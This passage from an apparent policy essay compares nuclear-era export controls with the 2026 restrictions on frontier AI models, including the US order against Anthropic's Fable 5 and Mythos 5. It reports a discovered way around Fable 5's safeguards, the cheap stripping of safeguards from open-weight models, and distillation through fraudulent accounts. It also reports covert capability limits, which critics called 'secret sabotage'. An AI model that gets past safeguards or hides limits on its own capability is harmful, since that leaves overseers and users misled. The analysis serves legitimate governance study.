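Miller gives two reasons why a power program might hold a government back from developing nuclear weapons. The first is that outsiders watch the country more closely. In the 60 declassified American intelligence assessments he used, all of countries that were seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons program 15% of the time if the country had a power program and 52% of the time if it did not. But they were not much more accurate about countries with power programs, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programs 48% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. The sample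 may also be skewed, since officials choose which assessments to declassify.

Analysts who looked for civilian reactors could miss a weapons program. In 1983, while Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, the CIA reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons program there and thought a program would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor.

The second reason is sanctions. Among countries seeking weapons, those with power programs faced American sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for the others. Sanctions can do serious damage because most power reactors use enriched fuel that only a few countries make.

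Sweden is an example of a civilian program hindering a military one. Its officials had planned to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of power reactors fueled with natural uranium. But the heavy water for those reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' agreement. Sweden would also have needed a reprocessing plant, which its small power program could not justify economically until 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice, and supplied it subject to American inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but by then a weapons program would have put its electricity plans at risk.

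Taiwan's officials faced the same problem in 1977, when the United States demanded an end to reprocessing. At a meeting on how to respond, most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the Americans controlled the fuel. South Korea had a similar reason to give way, since it was counting on nuclear power to reduce its dependence on imported oil after the 1973 oil crisis.

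Miller admits these are easy cases for his argument, because all three countries were friendly with the United States. Two, Taiwan and South Korea, also depended on American military support. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue even if they gave up the bomb, because many of the sanctions were also aimed at apartheid. India and Pakistan faced American nonproliferation sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it had other priorities in the region.

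Leverage also weakens when another supplier is willing to step in. Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers lowers their export standards, as do Sungyeol Choi and Il Soon Hwang in separate work. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, the decline of the American nuclear industry is leaving the United States with less to withhold.

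## Pressure to release restricted AI models in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred an American company from giving foreigners, even those in allied countries, its most capable AI models. This is the closest recent parallel to the nuclear secrecy of 1946, but in 1946 the government owned the plants, the fissile material and the secrets, whereas private companies built and owned the AI models and made the first decisions about who could use them. The government stepped in afterward, using export law.

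An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The leading American companies usually keep the weights of their best models private and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests to a model running on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. The developer can therefore monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access.

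### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared it would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations to find and repair flaws in important software.

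Anthropic's page *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model, which had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

The Trump administration wanted Mythos for itself but opposed giving it to many others. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the White House on April 17, the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month, officials told Anthropic they opposed its plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*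 says they cited security and a possible shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "compute is not a constraint." By early June, the company had invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

### The June export-control order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, especially about hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Access then changed several times in three weeks:

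| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small number of partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US organizations |
| July 1 | The public, worldwide | Selected US organizations |

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners'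 access to frontier AI.

The government's letter did not detail its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which later turned out to come from researchers at Amazon. The administration also feared more broadly that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse powerful models, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

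Anthropic objected that the method unlocked very little and that other public models could already do the same things. It argued that no leading developer could release anything new if the government recalled every model with a flaw this narrow. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

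The company later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the most serious example in the Amazon report, and all of them matched Fable 5. If those tests were sound, the order denied foreign attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own defense, and it had a lot to lose. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. It had also admitted that someone would probably find a much broader way around its safeguards eventually. Officials could reasonably worry about that, although the same risk applied to every other company's models.

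Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, found it absurd that officials would sell advanced AI chips to China while keeping Britain from using American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as "a munition in every press release" until the government believed it.

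On June 26 the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, as first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The same day, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their details with the government.

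The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to let government experts test its most powerful future models before release, which gave the government earlier knowledge of what the company was building, though not ownership of it.

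### Who wanted the models released

Customers mostly wanted fewer limits and better terms. Anthropic had secretly limited some of what Fable 5 could do, and AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage." It backed down within about a day of the launch, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge by use, because it was short of computing capacity, but in July it kept the model in its more expensive subscriptions. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable.

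Cyber defenders had a security argument for access because they could use the models to repair flaws before attackers found them. The June 12 order took Mythos 5 away from organizations doing this work. American organizations were the first to get it back, which suggests that officials were persuaded. But foreign companies also have software to protect, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

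Anthropic wanted to keep deciding who could use its models, unless the government could show through a proper legal process that a release was unsafe. It also wanted the same rules to apply to all its competitors. It was not asking for unrestricted release, and had itself withheld Mythos Preview.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the country lost access to a model it had helped make safer, much as the 1946 Act had cut it off from work its scientists had contributed to.

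British commentators soon asked whether the country should build its own AI. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British companies building products on American models would fall a step behind if such bans became common. Stan thought the refusal strengthened the case for models under British control. In July, Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies and needed better funding for startups and more of the underlying technology at home.

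These were arguments in the press, not a government program. The order lasted less than three weeks, too short a time to show what Britain would have done under a longer one. Building a competitive model takes money, chips and skilled people, and a government would be unlikely to commit them in response to such a short ban. The nuclear exclusion that began in 1946 lasted for years, and Britain built its own bomb during that time.

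### Chinese models that anyone can download

Governments and companies that could not get the best American models could use Chinese ones instead. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which users can download, adapt and run on their own computers. The developer cannot take back a model once someone has downloaded it. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes this open approach as a deliberate national choice.

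In 2026 these models were a few months behind the American ones at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on narrow tasks they matched American models released four or five months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The institute cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would catch up with the big jump made by Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June. It was about as good at hacking as an American model from February, while its general ability was closer to that of one from the previous December.

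Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Like Anthropic, Z.ai first gave its model only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after just two weeks of testing.

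In September an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committee notes that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Withholding it therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months. The committee adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

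#### The House chairs' report

The committee published its report on November 20, after a seven-month joint investigation with the House Select Committee on China. The two Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two companies use Chinese models. The rental company Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese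 developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

The chairs compared the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese AI could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

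The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model would take six months, but that model was embedded in a larger system. Running a downloaded model on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged. On the other hand, an AI model can be harder to trace than a Huawei radio on a tower, because a company can rename the model and build it into another product without telling buyers where it came from.

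The chairs also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from American models. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of responses from those models and copy their abilities. Keeping the weights secret does not prevent this, because anyone who can use a model can record its answers.

In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on an open-weight model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

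### New controls in China and the United States

Chinese AI models may become less available abroad. Since June, Chinese officials have held private talks on limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options discussed ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

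On October 16 two Chinese ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require permission for the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the country's leading general-purpose models as a main target.

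Under the Chinese draft, developers would face controls if they deployed a restricted model overseas, but not if foreign customers used it through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order in June had blocked that kind of access as well. The Chinese draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so it would not affect the models Airbnb and DoorDash were using. Its effect on future models is less certain, though open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

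China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, who pointed out that an export control is usually not a ban. The ministries took comments until November 15 and planned to publish a final list afterward. In the meantime, exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

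The United States next tightened its controls on computing power. A rule announced by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, took effect on November 19 and is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips in data centers outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to train new models but does not affect models they have already published.

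Some members of Congress want the United States to share more. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairs also called for a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. Such models could win back companies like Airbnb, but American developers could not withdraw the models after releasing them.

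## Which lessons apply to a withheld frontier AI

In 2026 the strongest known AI models belong to companies, but researchers have already proposed joint government projects to build frontier AI. If a government project held the world's strongest model, and allies, businesses and scientists were all asking to use it, the officials in charge would face much the same choice as the AEC did in the early 1950s.

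The nuclear record offers five possible lessons. Rival suppliers limit how long a monopoly can refuse to share. An agency told to promote a technology neglects its controls. A supplier can set conditions most easily before delivery. It can later withdraw some kinds of help but not others. It can also obtain inspection and restraint in exchange for sharing. All five lessons come from one technology, so their value depends partly on how closely AI resembles it.

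### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are popular in policy debates. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) begins its argument for clear federal AI rules with Eisenhower's 1953 speech. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that 32 countries run nuclear power plants while only nine have nuclear weapons, and proposes governing AI similarly by controlling specialized chips.

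In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that writers use that history for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings about what failed, and as a reason to take ambitious proposals seriously. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. Their differences matter more when copying a particular policy, such as leasing or inspection.

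*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of splitting the atom is a weapon. AI also has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have taken advanced chips into China and better software can make up for weaker chips. And a first nuclear bomb transforms a country's position at once, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually.

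The point about general usefulness is correct and affects all five lessons. The other two contrasts are overstated. Norway got around the shortage of uranium within a few years, and by 1959 there was a worldwide surplus. American planners in the early 1950s also cared a lot about whether the Soviet Union had 200 bombs or 600. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can buy time for AI, and American denial in the 1940s did little more than buy time.

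In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI has no line between peaceful use and weapons-making like the one in nuclear technology. A power company can run a reactor without making weapons-grade uranium or separating plutonium, so a supplier can allow the reactor and forbid the other two activities. But an AI model that helps chemists create drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

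The line between civilian and military nuclear technology was unclear. The AEC allowed exports of 90% enriched fuel for research reactors, and India had a civilian reason for separating plutonium. But inspectors could at least measure enrichment, and uranium enriched to 20% is no closer to weapons grade now than it was in 1955.

Regulators have tried to use computing power to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a common threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. Such a threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model would have the same dangerous abilities but fall far below the threshold. Governments also intend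 to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only the largest models, which would exempt more models with those older abilities.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style controls may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, controls on it could run into the same problems as the United States' restrictions on exporting strong encryption, which lasted about two decades. Those restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway and American software companies lost business. The weakened versions made for export left security flaws that were still causing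 trouble in 2023.

A withheld frontier model at first resembles nuclear technology more than encryption, because few others can afford to build one. It becomes more like encryption as cheaper models approach its capabilities.

### What a supplier can take back

A government could share its model as hosted access, as weights, or by publishing the methods behind it. Each has a rough nuclear equivalent.

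| Nuclear export | Nearest AI equivalent | What the supplier can withdraw | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased fuel | Hosted access | All future use, immediately | Customers keep the answers and can train another model on them |
| Reactor | Model weights | Updates and support | Recipients can copy weights, which need no fuel from the supplier |
| Trained people | Published methods | Nothing | A method reaches everyone at once but conveys less practical skill |

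Hosted access gives a supplier more control than the United States had over leased fuel. Recovering that fuel took decades and required the holder's consent, while Anthropic shut off two models on the day it received the June 2026 order. A host can also record every request, whereas the AEC's inspectors could only visit a reactor from time to time. But these records don't show why a customer made a request, and a bank checking its own software may look for the same flaw as a thief planning to rob it.

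Customers also keep the model's outputs. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, concludes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek almost certainly trained with the outputs of Western models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, reportedly after spending less than $6 million on training. A supplier can cut off a customer that trains a new model this way, but the new model will keep working.

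A model's weights are much harder to control than reactors. Someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes, and a second copy would be no harder to make. A country that received a reactor could not duplicate it that way.

Belfield suggests giving model weights only to licensed companies or agencies in participating countries, and compares this to sending low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. For AI, the inspectors would check that license holders did not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes.

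Controlling model weights would be harder than controlling nuclear fuel. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Reactor operators have to come back for more fuel, while weights never run out. Turning 20% enriched uranium into weapons-grade material takes an enrichment plant, whereas Klyman and Piliero point out that stripping a model's safeguards by training it further is easy and inexpensive.

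A model's weights need chips to run on, which may give chip suppliers some control. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless another party regularly renewed an electronic certificate. A supplier could then let the certificate lapse, much as a nuclear supplier could stop shipping fuel. However, these features were still in development when Belfield wrote, and they would not affect chips that customers already owned.

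Published AI methods resemble the reactor training and Geneva papers of the 1950s in that nobody can take them back. They spread much faster than the training did, because anyone can read a paper on the day it appears. But a method is of limited use without the computing power to apply it, just as reprocessing chemistry was of limited use without a shielded plant.

Keeping methods secret may not work for long. Hatz cites a study of the Manhattan Project by Toby Ord, who argued that key ideas in AI would leak even from a project as closely guarded as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind.

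A government that is unsure how dangerous its model is should begin with hosted access, because it can release the weights later but cannot take them back after doing so.

### How long a monopoly can refuse

Some countries will not be satisfied with hosted access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized countries must choose between falling behind and depending on American or Chinese models. A foreign host could copy a country's data or cut off its service. The monitoring that makes hosted access safer for the supplier also gives the customer a reason to distrust it, especially for military planning.

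Abecassis and colleagues want these countries to build a frontier model together, as Norway and the Netherlands did with a reactor. But the AI project would face a much higher barrier. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, against 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. That would be more than six times what those countries had in 2025, but less than half of what the United States already had.

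The cost of the most expensive training run is also rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that it will go from $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. They think clever methods could make up for part of the difference, but they are promoting the project and so have reason to be optimistic. A country shut out of frontier AI could not catch up as cheaply as Norway did with its first reactor.

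Belgium used its uranium to demand nuclear knowledge, and some allies could bargain in a similar way today, the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines and Taiwan with its chips. Belfield thinks they could threaten to support a rival project if the United States excluded them from its own. But they would much rather join the American project, and the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense.

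Chinese open-weight models limit a monopoly sooner than any new multinational project could. The head start from withholding Mythos Preview lasted only about five months. Anyone can get an open-weight model immediately and without inspection, whereas a buyer who turned to a less strict uranium supplier in the 1950s still had to wait for delivery.

Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models, which would make a monopoly last longer. China's draft export controls suggest that it may do this, but Chinese developers were still publishing strong models in the autumn of 2026.

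The lesson about rival suppliers therefore applies strongly to AI, but some refusals are still useful. A lead of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers catch up. Once customers can download something almost as good, the supplier mainly loses goodwill by refusing. Officials holding an AI model would need to compare it regularly with what others offer, to avoid withholding something that is hardly secret, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to do with Norway.

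### Setting terms before delivery

India already had a working reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium when Canada and the United States first told it that its promises ruled out nuclear explosives.

Timing matters less with hosted access, because the supplier can change the terms later. But customers who cannot rely on a supplier have a reason to leave, as Indian officials concluded over Tarapur.

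Timing matters even more for model weights than it did for reactors. A reactor owner may need fuel and spare parts for decades, while someone who has downloaded a model may need nothing more from its developer. A license can still restrict what the recipient does. Abecassis and colleagues note that the license for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. A court might enforce that ban against a company but could do little about a foreign army.

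The terms should also cover what recipients make with a model. The 1954 Act's guarantee left out the plutonium a reactor would make. A contract that restricted only the original model would leave a similar gap, because a customer could train a new model on the original's answers.

Officials may not know early on which terms they will need. Vermeer describes this as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to change. The American officials who designed the research-reactor agreements thought they had years to deal with plutonium from power reactors.

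Short contracts are one way around this. The 1955 agreement with Israel lasted five years, and the Tarapur agreement lasted 30. Even five years would be a long time in AI, given how quickly models improve. A supplier of hosted access could renew its terms every few months, but a supplier of weights could do so only for later versions, because the recipient would keep the version it already had.

### Promotion and control in one agency

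The AEC's record only partly supports the claim that agencies neglect controls on the technologies they promote. The AEC put cost and convenience first when it allowed highly enriched fuel abroad, but it also tightened its radiation limits despite objections.

The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and works to make sure that countries develop it safely. Law and Ho have studied this dual mission for lessons about AI, and Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would do the same for frontier AI.

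There is a good argument for combining them at the international level, because governments can refuse to join an agency, and many would have little reason to join one that only inspected them.

The argument is weaker at home, where companies must obey the law whether or not an agency helps them. AI companies also need less promotion than the nuclear industry did. In the 1950s, few American companies were willing to pay the full cost of a reactor. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

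A government that ran its own AI project would want it to succeed. Officials might want to sell access to pay for computing, or offer it to allies as a diplomatic favor. If the same officials also judged whether the model was safe to share, they would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC. Several authors in Hatz's review recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit AI developers. For a government project, that body would also need the power to block a release and its own experts to judge the test results.

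### What access can buy

Nuclear suppliers got some restraint in return for their help. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make nuclear weapons had yet resisted doing so. Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea later gave up their programs, partly to keep American fuel or reactors, but India went ahead in spite of its suppliers.

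O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapted Eisenhower's offer to AI. O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead an agreement with three commitments:

- Members would regulate frontier AI at home so that it met common safety standards.
- They would share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
- They would keep countries outside the agreement from undermining it, for example by controlling exports of AI chips.

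The benefits would compensate members for accepting regulation, and the chip controls would deter them from leaving. Poorer countries could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe warns against sharing chips or weights in a way that lets a country keep them after breaking the agreement. Hosted access avoids this because a country that left would lose access.

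Belfield proposes a similar bargain with stronger enforcement. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members could sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the International AI Agency's standards. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. The suppliers would also be easier to organize than nuclear suppliers. According to Belfield, each item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

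AI Frontiers doubts that this concentration will last, since Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Governments will also have less need for restricted chips if freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes. Belfield concedes that the proposals would make much less sense if better methods sharply reduced the computing needed for frontier models. The bargain therefore weakens as the advantage of the newest chips shrinks.

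It is also unclear how much inspection a host could get in exchange for access to its model. The host can monitor how a country uses that model, but this reveals nothing about models the country is building itself. The agreements of the 1950s had the same limit, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty later removed for its members. Removing it for AI would require checks on data centers. Belfield would start with documents that companies publish, then monitor chips remotely, and only later send inspectors. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree on its model for full inspections until the early 1970s, and AI inspections would have to be developed faster to be useful.

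Rivals may also see the arrangement as a way to protect an American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study included in Hatz's review, blame this suspicion for the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join Chips for Peace, and Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely. But Chinese developers publish many of the best models that anyone can download, so an agreement without China would leave out the main alternative supplier.

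In *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Hatz and a co-author raise three difficulties with this kind of bargain. AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade material, and testing whether an advanced model is safe is still very hard. Competition makes it hard for the leaders to promise convincingly to put safety first. Restricting chips could deepen international divisions and provoke an arms race.

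They suggest paying more attention to what models can do, and use if-then commitments as an example. In such a commitment, a developer or government agrees in advance to take certain precautions or stop if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Until then, development continues. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents the approach as a way to prepare for risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

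Some companies already act in roughly this way. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 report that several developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The center wants a permanent forum in which developers and outside security experts decide which abilities need limits, so that companies do not decide alone.

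A government could use if-then commitments to decide how to share an AI model. It might promise to release the weights once freely available models matched its model on agreed tests of dangerous abilities. Until then it would offer hosted access, with stricter checks on customers who wanted those abilities. Customers would know what to expect, and the government would not have to defend a refusal that no longer protected anyone. But both sides would have to trust the tests. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government could not agree on how much a single flaw in a model's safeguards mattered. The promises would also bind only the governments that made them, so a rival could still release a comparable model first.
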